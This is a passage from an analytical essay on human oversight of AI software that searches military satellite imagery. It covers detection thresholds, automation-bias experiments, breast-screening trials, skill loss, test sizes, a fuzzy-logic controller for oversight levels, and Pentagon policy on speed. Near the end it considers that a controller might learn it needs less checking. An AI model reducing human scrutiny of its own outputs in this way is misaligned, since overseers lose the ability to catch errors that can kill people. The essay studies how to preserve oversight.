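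If this reading is right, the careful analyst with a filtered queue is close to typical at NGA. Automation is more advanced in selecting images than in examining them, and an analyst who still does all the examining by hand may not feel like a supervisor.

The "virtuous data cycle" that Baker describes, in which analysts' observations are returned to the software as training examples, draws only on images that analysts opened. If the software helped to choose those images, the new examples will mostly show the kinds of launcher it could already find and leave out the ones it missed. Adding the results of random checks would supply a few of the missed ones.

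### Speed and volume

NGA's published claims about Maven mostly concern speed. Officials have used the figure of 80 per cent in at least three ways:

- Whitworth said in his 2025 keynote that the time the models take to process imagery had improved by 80 per cent in a year.
- Defense One reported his figure as the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target.
- Markham said that military commands reported a cut of "as much as 80 percent in some cases" in the time needed to detect objects of interest.

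Suppose an image takes an hour to reach the ground station, the software takes ten minutes to process it, and a supervisor needs three hours to check the flags. Cutting the software's processing time by 80 per cent saves eight minutes out of 250, or about 3 per cent. Cutting the whole time from appearance to detection by 80 per cent would save far more.

None of the claims includes recall or a false-alarm rate. Whitworth said in 2025, in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency was running its models. Speed is a reasonable measure of computing capacity but not of accuracy, since software that misses half the launchers can run just as fast. NGA has since set up a task force to evaluate the return on its AI tools and cut duplication, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney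 on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. The task force could produce better figures if it counts missed objects against the tools.

Whitworth said that a cell of 20 people at Fort Bragg, using NGA Maven and Maven Smart System, had matched and even exceeded the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000. He added that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision if the cell did nothing else. That is longer than the ten seconds allowed per tile in the launcher search, but a decision about a target involves much more than recognising a launcher.

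### Pierson's case for machine-first detection

Pierson wants supervision to be the norm. Software would do the first pass on all imagery, and units would scan by hand only when necessary and would have to justify doing so. She argues that there is too much imagery for people to examine, that the software detects objects well enough, and that the alternative is imagery nobody examines.

The claim about volume is the easiest to defend. Pierson writes that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, and Bredenkamp expects NGA's intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If analysts dismissed most of those pictures as unnecessary and concentrated on the places they consider important, they could miss surprises, which are likely to come from unfamiliar activity elsewhere. By the estimate that Lopez reported, concentrating on familiar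 places had already left analysts less than a tenth of their time for such activity.

The objection that a shortage of people also limits checking is harder to answer. If the imagery triples, the loose threshold produces 3,267 flags, which take nine hours to check instead of three. A unit with no spare analysts will probably switch to the strict threshold, which cuts the work to about an hour and a half but misses 90 of the 300 launchers instead of 30. Pierson could fairly reply that searching by hand would still take about ninety times as long. But her argument holds only if units add supervisors as the imagery grows, although she presents machine-first detection mainly as a way to free analysts for interpretation.

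Software for searching bulk imagery does not need to be very good to improve on what it replaces. In three hours an analyst could open about 1,080 tiles, and if she chose them at random she would find about one launcher. The software finds 90, and checking its results takes her the same three hours. Even a detector that found only 10 per cent of the launchers would do far better than random search.

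Analysts do not choose tiles at random, however. Suppose half the launchers are in 1,000 tiles around known bases. An analyst who starts there could find up to 50 in under three hours, and a detector whose recall fell to 30 per cent in snow would do worse. Pierson is more cautious about the exact identification that targeting requires, so her claim that the technology is mature is much stronger for directing attention to a place than for identifying the object there.

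In her account of Chinese surveillance at sea, she also replies that the advantage there comes from watching continuously and does not require classifying every ship correctly. If software finds a ship 60 per cent of the time on each satellite pass, and the misses are independent, it will find the ship at least once in three passes 94 per cent of the time. Misses are close to independent for ships on open water, but the software may miss a launcher all three times if it is parked under the same netting on every pass. Pierson also compares imagery analysis with radiology, where researchers have tested machine-first reading in clinical trials, but a tumour does not change its appearance to defeat the software.

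Her remaining claim is that unexamined imagery is worse than imagery only software has examined, and the launcher search supports this. If launchers are scattered at random, a valley of 1,000 tiles has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one before the search. If the software flags nothing there, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

The commander may hear "no launchers" instead of "a 10 per cent chance". A commander who hears that a valley is clear may move troops through it without first sending a drone, which they might have done had they known that nobody had looked. The 10 per cent figure is also valid only if the software misses each launcher independently. If one unit has hidden all its launchers in that valley in the same way, an empty result should hardly change the estimate made before the search. Reports could partly address these problems by stating what the software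 searched for and its recall in similar terrain, if someone has measured it.

Pierson's rule on manual scanning could make that measurement difficult. A random check of 1,000 unflagged tiles has only a 10 per cent chance of finding a launcher, so it would be hard to justify as a search, but over many nights such checks improve the estimate of how much the software misses. Pierson wants any approval to use a model to include performance monitoring, and she wants agencies to keep validating models as conditions change. Random checks could count as part of that monitoring and would then need no separate justification. If a unit treated them as manual scanning, it would probably stop doing them.

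Even then, her comparison applies only to imagery that nobody would have opened. If an analyst already checks a depot every week, the software has to be compared with that analyst's work, including their knowledge of what is normal there.

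## How people perform as software does more

Most experiments on how people perform alongside software have tested students, pilots or doctors, not imagery analysts. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested the expectation that more automation improves results while the software works but worsens them when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Some simulated air traffic control or drone control, and others used simpler laboratory tasks.

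Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked how well people did with each, treating two versions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from +1 (more automation always went with a higher score) to −1 (always with a lower one). The table shows the averages. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the task and what the software is doing.

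| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit of automation. Performance with working automation rose in 12 of the 16 experiments and fell in only one. The costs were less consistent. After a breakdown, people used to more automation did worse in five of nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of eleven experiments and rose in two. Rankings leave out the size of each effect, so a unit cannot use a correlation of −0.34 to estimate how many launchers its analysts would miss if the software went down.

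### Where the costs rise

In six of the experiments, one version of the software only gathered and interpreted information, and another also selected an action or carried it out. In these six, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown, so both the benefit and the harm were stronger than in the full set. The researchers suggested that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, which helps them when the software stops working.

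For imagery, that boundary falls between supervision and approval. An officer deciding whether to send a drone over a depot has to consider why forty trucks are there and what else the drone could be watching. If the software recommends sending the drone, the officer can approve without considering either question, and will have more to work out if the software fails.

The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, and researchers who worked on the meta-analysis ran both. Another of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found lower workload and higher situation awareness when software selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. The drawbacks probably increase at this boundary, but these data aren't enough to tell by how much.

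In these experiments the automation also stopped and left people to do the job by hand, whereas imagery software usually keeps running when it fails. A detector that encounters snow for the first time, for example, keeps producing boxes, and nothing prompts the supervisor to take over. The meta-analysis counted a failure to notice wrong or missing advice as one sign of poor situation awareness, so its closest result to this kind of failure is the −0.29 for situation awareness, which only just reached statistical significance.

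### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the laboratory evidence because only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, military staff working outside their own specialty did worse with more automation, even while it worked. A second group of military personnel and a group of air traffic controllers showed no consistent change, and airline pilots did better. The four correlations average about +0.05, compared with +0.51 for all the experiments. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, automating more of the procedures raised the situation awareness of licensed nuclear plant operators but did not change their performance or workload. They accept that the laboratory pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

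Their criticism is stronger on the benefits of automation than on its costs. Only one of the four experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown. It found no cost, but one experiment cannot show that experience protects people. A correlation of zero also means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and a real difference can easily go undetected in small samples of professionals.

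Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested twelve professional pilots on a task close to the approval stage. In a simulator, they followed a set path, corrected warning lights and gauges, and attacked targets that appeared on the ground about once a minute. In one version the computer found and identified the target, chose a weapon and fired it. In the other it did everything except fire, and the pilot checked its choices before releasing the weapon. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they released the weapon themselves, against 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. Hancock took this as support for leaving the release to the pilot.

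The rest of the results are mixed. Hancock reports that pilots kept to the path best when the computer did all the targeting, but the average errors he gives in the text are 1.19 for manual flight and 1.37 with automation, which would mean automation made flying worse. One of the two must be a mistake. The pilots also performed almost perfectly on the targets in every version, so the experiment had little chance of showing a difference in targeting.

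The study's most useful result for oversight is that the pilots noticed a planted error on all but one occasion. At the end of the run in which the computer did the firing, it chose the wrong weapon for the last target. But the run lasted only six minutes, and the pilots knew that Hancock would ask them how many targets the system had destroyed correctly. A supervisor on an eight-hour shift has a harder job, and often nobody asks her for such a count.

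### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to overlook what it does not flag. A supervisor makes the first error when she confirms a crane lorry as a launcher because the software labelled it one. She makes the second when she misses an unmarked launcher beside a marked one. The cueing experiments with radar images and simulated drones mostly concerned the second error.

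Agreeing with software is sensible when the software is usually right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. At the loose threshold in the launcher search, only 8 per cent of the flags are real, so a supervisor is right to reject most of them. To tell whether she is biased, her unit has to count both the false alarms she accepts and the launchers she rejects.

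Procedures, like bias, can lead operators to defer to an automated system. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automatic tracking and friend-or-foe systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The units' usual practice was to default to the automated settings, so an operator who wanted to question the system would also have had to depart from that practice.

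In an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), one of the six that covered both information and decision support, eighteen people did a simulated command task in which they decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some versions of the software organised the relevant information, and others recommended a decision. People decided faster when the software was right. When it was right 80 per cent of the time, its wrong recommendations harmed accuracy more than its wrong information did. Someone looking at organised information still has to compare the units, and may notice while doing so that an entry makes no sense.

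Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test, in which 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft using advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system, and how thoroughly the adviser had been tested or trained. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

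The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that there is no reason to expect soldiers to differ in identifying aircraft. That is hard to accept of imagery analysts, whose years of practice give them their own judgement to weigh against the software's. The result probably applies better to a watch officer who has only a dot on a map to judge from.

Training in a task gives people only limited protection against wrong suggestions from software, judging by the medical experiments reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when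 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate from its software, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the risk in an ordinary clinic is lower than these numbers suggest. But the sequence resembles what happens when a unit moves a detector to new terrain. People come to trust the software in the desert, and it then starts making frequent errors in the snow before they have reason to trust it less.

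Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If analysts behave the same way, a second person who checks a detection knowing that a colleague has confirmed it will add less protection than one who checks it without knowing.

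The closest evidence on objects that software overlooks is an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service, who examined 60 cases with and without software. On the cancers that the software missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors. If a similar drop applied to the launcher search, a person who opened every tile that the software had cleared, knowing that it had cleared them, would find about four of the ten missed launchers instead of seven.

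### Breast screening as a test of machine-first reading

The strongest evidence that software and people can search images well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the method being tested, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for the 105,934 women randomly assigned to one method or the other. The next table combines those results with the trial's earlier ones, which Sánchez reports.

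| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the same as recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software method also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The second row matters most for oversight, because cancers that appear between screenings include those that the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that the rate of these cancers would be no more than 20 per cent higher with software. It was 12 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial met its aim but did not prove that the software reduced such cancers. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed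 anyone.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Gommers made this point in HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Catch More Hard-to-Detect Breast Cancers*, describing a method in which a radiologist does the reading with support from AI. The trial therefore mostly removed second looks. In the launcher search, the software removes even the first look for 98,911 of 100,000 tiles, and MASAI provides no evidence about that. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists a closer comparison, a simulation in which the software cleared every examination scoring 3 or below with no human reading. The researchers chose that cut-off to exclude about half the examinations, and two radiologists would still have read the other half.

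Cancer screening programmes can also find out what they missed, because a woman whose cancer went unseen will usually develop symptoms and the hospital will record the diagnosis. But a launcher that the software missed may drive away and never appear in any record. Armed forces could still copy the trial's method by choosing at random which areas software searches first and which areas analysts search by hand, then comparing both sets of results with later intelligence. They would be able to confirm fewer cases than the Swedish researchers did, and launchers that the enemy did not hide for long would be overrepresented.

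Medical software can fail to work as expected in a new setting even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54 per cent of cancers, against 44 per cent for the first human reader, but was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. When researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the images differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's decision threshold.

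Those researchers were looking for problems. By contrast, a sepsis warning system that Sánchez describes was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before an independent team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were wrong. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall rates. Misses caused by an enemy's new netting could be even harder to notice, because the software would flag fewer launchers and a commander might read the drop as a withdrawal.

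Updating the software may not solve this either. When researchers compared two versions of the software family used in MASAI on Norwegian records, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so no software could have found them. But if a military unit tests a new model only on launchers its analysts already know about, the model could likewise score better without finding any more of the hidden ones.

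### When the advice is a conclusion

A person can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but checking a written conclusion can take as much reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez suggests this may explain why software helps radiologists and endoscopists but did not help the 50 doctors in a randomised trial of GPT-4, an older language model. The doctors worked through complicated written cases and scored a median of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

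This result shows that a human check does not always improve a decision. The doctors had access to a better answer than their own and mostly failed to benefit from it, perhaps because they asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not measure why. Its six cases all had known answers, unlike most questions about an enemy's intentions. For the approval stage, the trial suggests that a person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad will sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and that giving that person the final say prevents neither error.

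### Skills that go unused

Radiologists in MASAI kept reading images, but a supervisor stops searching whole images. Whether she can still catch the software's errors after a year depends partly on the type of error. She still practises telling launchers from crane lorries, because the software sends her both every night. She gets much less practice at searching an unmarked image and at knowing what a place normally looks like.

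*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer. The work is repetitive, but they see many normal images. At the loose threshold, a supervisor sees 999 empty tiles a night, and the software chose each one because something in it resembled a launcher. She could become expert at recognizing the software's typical mistakes while growing less familiar with ordinary fields and farmyards.

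The most direct evidence of skill loss that Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors began routinely using software that marks possible growths. Researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

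The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain some of that drop. The drop remained when they adjusted for other differences they had recorded. Even if the software caused it, three months is too short to tell whether the loss lasts or whether a few weeks of unaided work would reverse it. The doctors had learned to find growths without help. An analyst who joins a unit where software already searches the imagery may never learn to search it unaided, and no before-and-after comparison would detect that.

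Some ways of using software keep people practising. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If they cleared a woman but the software flagged her mammogram, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious area marked. The first two readers thus made their own judgement, and the software could still catch what they missed. This adds work, so no armed force could do it for all its imagery, but a unit could do it for the few depots it cares about most, where analysts already look every week.

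### What AI training covers

Rear Adm. Baker of NGA said in June 2026 that all new employees must show some ability in AI and data management and that all employees must take training in both, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). The agency was rebuilding its workforce after the previous year's government job cuts. Shortly before Baker spoke, one of the agency's deputy directors for human development had expressed fears that staff would depend on AI so much that their skills would atrophy.

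The training requirement addresses a weakness, because analysts who understand thresholds and training data can better question a score or an empty result. NGA had already announced a separate course and certificate in responsible AI for everyone who writes or uses its imagery software. The newer requirement covers the whole agency, about 14,500 civilian, military and contract staff, so much of the training probably has to be general.

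General training may not reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI, which is about as much as a beginner would know after a short course. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that teaching someone a little makes that person less careful. Sánchez reports a more direct test with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six cases, and the half who received advice containing serious errors in three of them reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but the training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

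Knowing how the software works also does not teach anyone what a launcher looks like under netting. Baker's public remarks covered AI and data skills but not practice at searching imagery unaided. He also hopes the AI agent he uses at work will one day help train him. An agent could give analysts useful practice, for example by having them search unmarked images of places they cover, but it might miss the same things as the detector if it learned from the same examples.

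The agency could test the training by giving analysts two sets of images before and after the course. It would count how many errors they catch in a set containing known software errors, and how many launchers they find in a set with no software marks. Repeating both tests a year later would show whether the analysts were getting worse at finding launchers unaided while getting better at catching software errors.

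## Deciding when to hand over more of the work

A unit moves from analysis to supervision when its people stop searching images that the software has cleared. It moves to approval when the person who confirms a detection stops examining the evidence behind it. Each move removes a check that used to catch some errors, so a named person should authorize it, with evidence that the remaining checks are good enough.

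### What to show first

Whoever decides whether to hand over more of the work needs to know how often the software misses objects and raises false alarms in the place and season where the unit will use it. They also need the error rates of the software and its supervisor working together. A unit that tests only the software can overestimate its results, because the supervisor may wrongly reject some of the objects the software finds. The fair comparison is with what analysts find in the same area under the present arrangement.

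The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the model, and to use an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the ones the model trained on. Before moving to a stage where a person approves the system's recommendations, a unit could add wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the approver rejects.

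The unit also needs a tested way to return to the earlier stage. Without software, one analyst would need about 35 eight-hour shifts to search all 100,000 tiles. She covers 2,880 tiles in a shift, about 3 per cent, so the plan has to list the places she would search first. Arthur and colleagues open their essay with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An analyst who had spent a year only checking flags would find it harder to search without the software when it failed. Switching the software off for a shift, with some known launchers among the images, would show the problem before a real failure. Someone also needs the authority to order the return, and must do so when measured misses reach a set level.

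### How many launchers a test needs

Suppose the software misses a share *p* of launchers, and the unit tests it on *n* launchers whose positions are already known. If the misses are independent, the chance that the software finds every one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 10 per cent and 29 launchers, that is 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. Software that missed 10 per cent or more would therefore pass less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say that 29 finds without a miss support a miss rate below 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent takes 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. If the software misses a launcher or two, the test has to be larger:

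| Misses in the test | Launchers needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Launchers needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The unit has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tries 29 launchers, sees one miss and carries on to 46, the software gets two chances to pass. Software that misses 10 per cent of launchers would then pass about 7 per cent of the time.

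Good software can also fail a small test. A detector that misses 5 per cent of launchers has a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29 in a test. The software in the launcher search, which misses 10 per cent at the loose threshold, would almost never pass, although it may still be far better than leaving the tiles unopened. The commander therefore has to decide what miss rate is tolerable before anyone can work out how many examples the test needs.

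Finding the examples is harder than the arithmetic. The unit cannot use launchers that the software found, because every one would count as a success. If it searches random tiles by hand, it finds about one launcher in every 1,000 tiles. Collecting 29 launchers takes about 81 hours. Collecting 299 takes about 830 hours and requires searching three regions the size of the one in the example. The unit can also get some known launchers from other intelligence, and it can park its own vehicles under netting and photograph them.

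Pictures of the same scene don't count as separate examples. If a unit tests the software on 299 pictures of one column of tanks on one road, the software will probably succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. A unit that wanted 299 separate examples for each of four seasons in each of three kinds of terrain would need 3,588.

Right after the first snowfall, the unit has no examples from the new conditions. If it then collects five launchers in snow and the software finds all five, the result supports only the claim that the software misses fewer than 45 per cent of launchers in snow. The Pentagon manual allows testers to use artificial images, which would quickly enlarge the sample, but those images would include only the difficulties their makers thought of. Until it has more real examples, the unit can run the software in the background and keep analysts searching the places that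 matter most.

### Setting oversight by the commander's risk

Testing before each move assumes that a unit stays at one stage for some time. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose setting the level of oversight separately for every detection. Writing at the US Army War College about choosing targets in a large war, they expected satellites and software to produce thousands of possible targets in a short time, more than analysts could recheck before the targets moved.

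The controller takes two inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander turns a dial to show how much risk is acceptable, and the detection model supplies its confidence in the target. The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method in which a number can belong partly to two classes. For example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate".

Nine rules set the level of human involvement, one for each pairing of confidence and risk tolerance, which are each rated low, moderate or high. Human involvement is at its maximum when both are low, moderate when both are moderate, and at its minimum when both are high. At the maximum, a person verifies the result of every step, from finding the target to choosing a weapon and checking for danger to friendly forces and civilians. At the minimum, software does all of those steps. At the moderate level, software also does them all,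 but a person must inspect a result if the model's confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict limit. An officer always makes the final decision to strike.

Lowrance and colleagues work through a case with a risk tolerance of 33 and a confidence of 66:

1. The tolerance is half low and half moderate, and the confidence is half moderate and half high.
2. Four of the nine rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
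3. Each rule's answer has a value: 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The moderate-moderate rule adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the total.
4. The controller adds up all four results. A total below 0.25 means minimum involvement, a total above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

The other three rules can each add between 0 and 0.25, so the total lies between 0.125 and 0.875. It falls outside the moderate band only if all three add 0 or all three add 0.25. Almost any sensible set of rules would therefore give this detection moderate oversight.

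The method makes a commander state how much risk is acceptable, and it saves analysts' time for doubtful detections. But it relies on the model's confidence scores being accurate. Lowrance and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer will probably make mistakes with partly concealed ones in winter. If the software misidentifies a crane lorry in snow with high confidence, and the commander has set a high risk tolerance, the controller assigns minimum oversight to the error. A unit could replace the score with the share of such detections that proved correct in similar conditions, but it would again need examples from those conditions.

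The controller acts only on detections, so missed launchers never reach it. Lowrance and colleagues accept that analysts have to find these launchers by spot-checking images without cues from the software.

The commander's dial is also hard to interpret, because a setting of 33 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. One of their examples of high tolerance is a unit whose troops are about to be overrun. The dial would then reduce checking when the officer making the final decision had the least time and possibly no image to look at. They call the officer's decision a failsafe, but it is one only if the officer can tell when a target has been misidentified, such as a lorry mistaken for a launcher.

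Much of the control also lies with whoever writes the nine rules and sets the upper limit of "low". The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that design is the main point of control over such systems, and that real-time human oversight cannot reliably make up for a bad design. On that view, a unit should review the rules as carefully as it tests the detector.

Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments to future work. They suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to ask for, with rewards or penalties depending on whether people had to correct its earlier decisions. The danger is that if hurried officers stopped correcting errors, the system would learn that its decisions needed less checking.

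### Accrediting the model

A unit cannot do all this testing by itself. In 2024 NGA began a pilot to set common standards, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, which covers generative AI as well as computer vision. Whitworth, then NGA's director, linked the pilot to the need to identify objects correctly, telling reporters that a mistake could mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He hoped it would lead to the same standards across the Defense Department. In March 2025 the agency named Mark Munsell its director of AI standards, according to AFCEA's *Greater Emphasis on AI at NGA* (2025).

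Accreditation, as NGA (2024) defines it, evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". It shows that a programme builds and tests its models sensibly, but not how many launchers a model misses in a particular valley in January, so the unit still needs local evidence before it changes the stage of automation.

An advantage of examining procedures rather than a single model is that the procedures can stay the same when the model changes. NGA could in principle let a retrained model keep its accreditation if the developers followed the approved method. It is unclear whether the pilot works that way, and MeriTalk's 2025 report described the agency accrediting two individual models.

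### Frozen models and retrained ones

Pierson calls the approval of fixed versions "unilateral disarmament on a schedule" and wants approvals to cover retraining, updating and performance monitoring. The Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit cut the time to update models that find underwater targets from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

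The argument for freezing the model is that test results apply only to the version tested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test. If a unit can confirm ten launchers a month in new terrain, it needs about three months to confirm 29. With weekly updates, the model would change about a dozen times before the test of the first version was complete.

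Pentagon testers have disagreed about whether testing can keep up with AI models as they develop. Beyrodt (2023), in *Test Design Policies and Practices*, a test director's briefing, called continuous operational testing of a system containing AI "not executable". He proposed testing the system when it arrived and then running regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The 2024 manual requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue while forces use it. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise want testing to become a process that starts early, instead of a single event.

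Regression tests are probably the workable compromise. Each new version would have to do as well as the old one on a hidden set of images, plus any recent examples the unit had gathered, or the old version would stay in use. But a fixed test set becomes less reliable the more it is used. If a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and developers submit 20 bad versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Developers may also learn from the results which kinds of image the test contains. The manual allows testers to enlarge the independent test set over time, which would be a partial remedy.

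Some changes call for more than a regression test. Under the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidance, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, programmes should plan to update their assessments when training data falls outside the original scope, when conditions drift, or when the wider context changes. For systems subject to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, such a change can restart the formal review. A detector retrained on its first pictures of snow would then get more scrutiny than one retrained on more pictures of the same desert, which seems right.

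### The push for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum signed on 9 January. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He directed that the latest commercial models be ready for use within 30 days of public release. He listed test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

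Hegseth wants operators to try software, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This speed matters because an enemy that changes its netting every month would defeat a detector that took six months to approve. Pierson agrees that delay also harms people, and calls endless experimentation "a decision to lose slowly". But she would keep gates, giving every project explicit criteria for moving into regular use and a date on which it ends if it has not met them.

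*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the opposing case. It argues that the software's performance outside its training conditions degrades "unpredictably and without warning", and that operators cannot consistently spot the failures in time. It expects enemies to exploit that weakness, for instance by feeding the software misleading data. It also argues that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping", so a human check added after fast deployment will not make up for missing tests.

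The memorandum gives programmes strong reasons to choose speed. It calls for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, use and effect on missions, and says that future funding will depend mainly on the last two. It sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for software. The 30-day rule is also aimed at commercial frontier models, but the 2024 test manual does not apply to generative AI, so the models due to arrive fastest were outside the manual's testing procedures when the department issued the rule.

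*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The new board cannot waive those provisions, but it could probably waive parts of the test manual that rest only on department policy.

How long a gate should take depends on what the software will do after passing it. If the software only sorts images that nobody would otherwise open, a short test is enough, provided nobody treats the unflagged images as clear. If its label will replace a person's review of the evidence before a strike, an error can kill people, so it is worth waiting for the 299 examples. Running the software in the background during the wait also produces evidence.

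### Drifting into the next stage

None of these gates works if a unit changes stage without noticing. Suppose its procedure requires an analyst to confirm every flag, and she has three hours a night for the 1,089 flags, or about ten seconds each. If the number of flags grows by 20 per cent a year, roughly the rate NGA expects for its data, and the unit hires nobody, she will have about seven seconds for each after two years, under five after four, and just over three after six.

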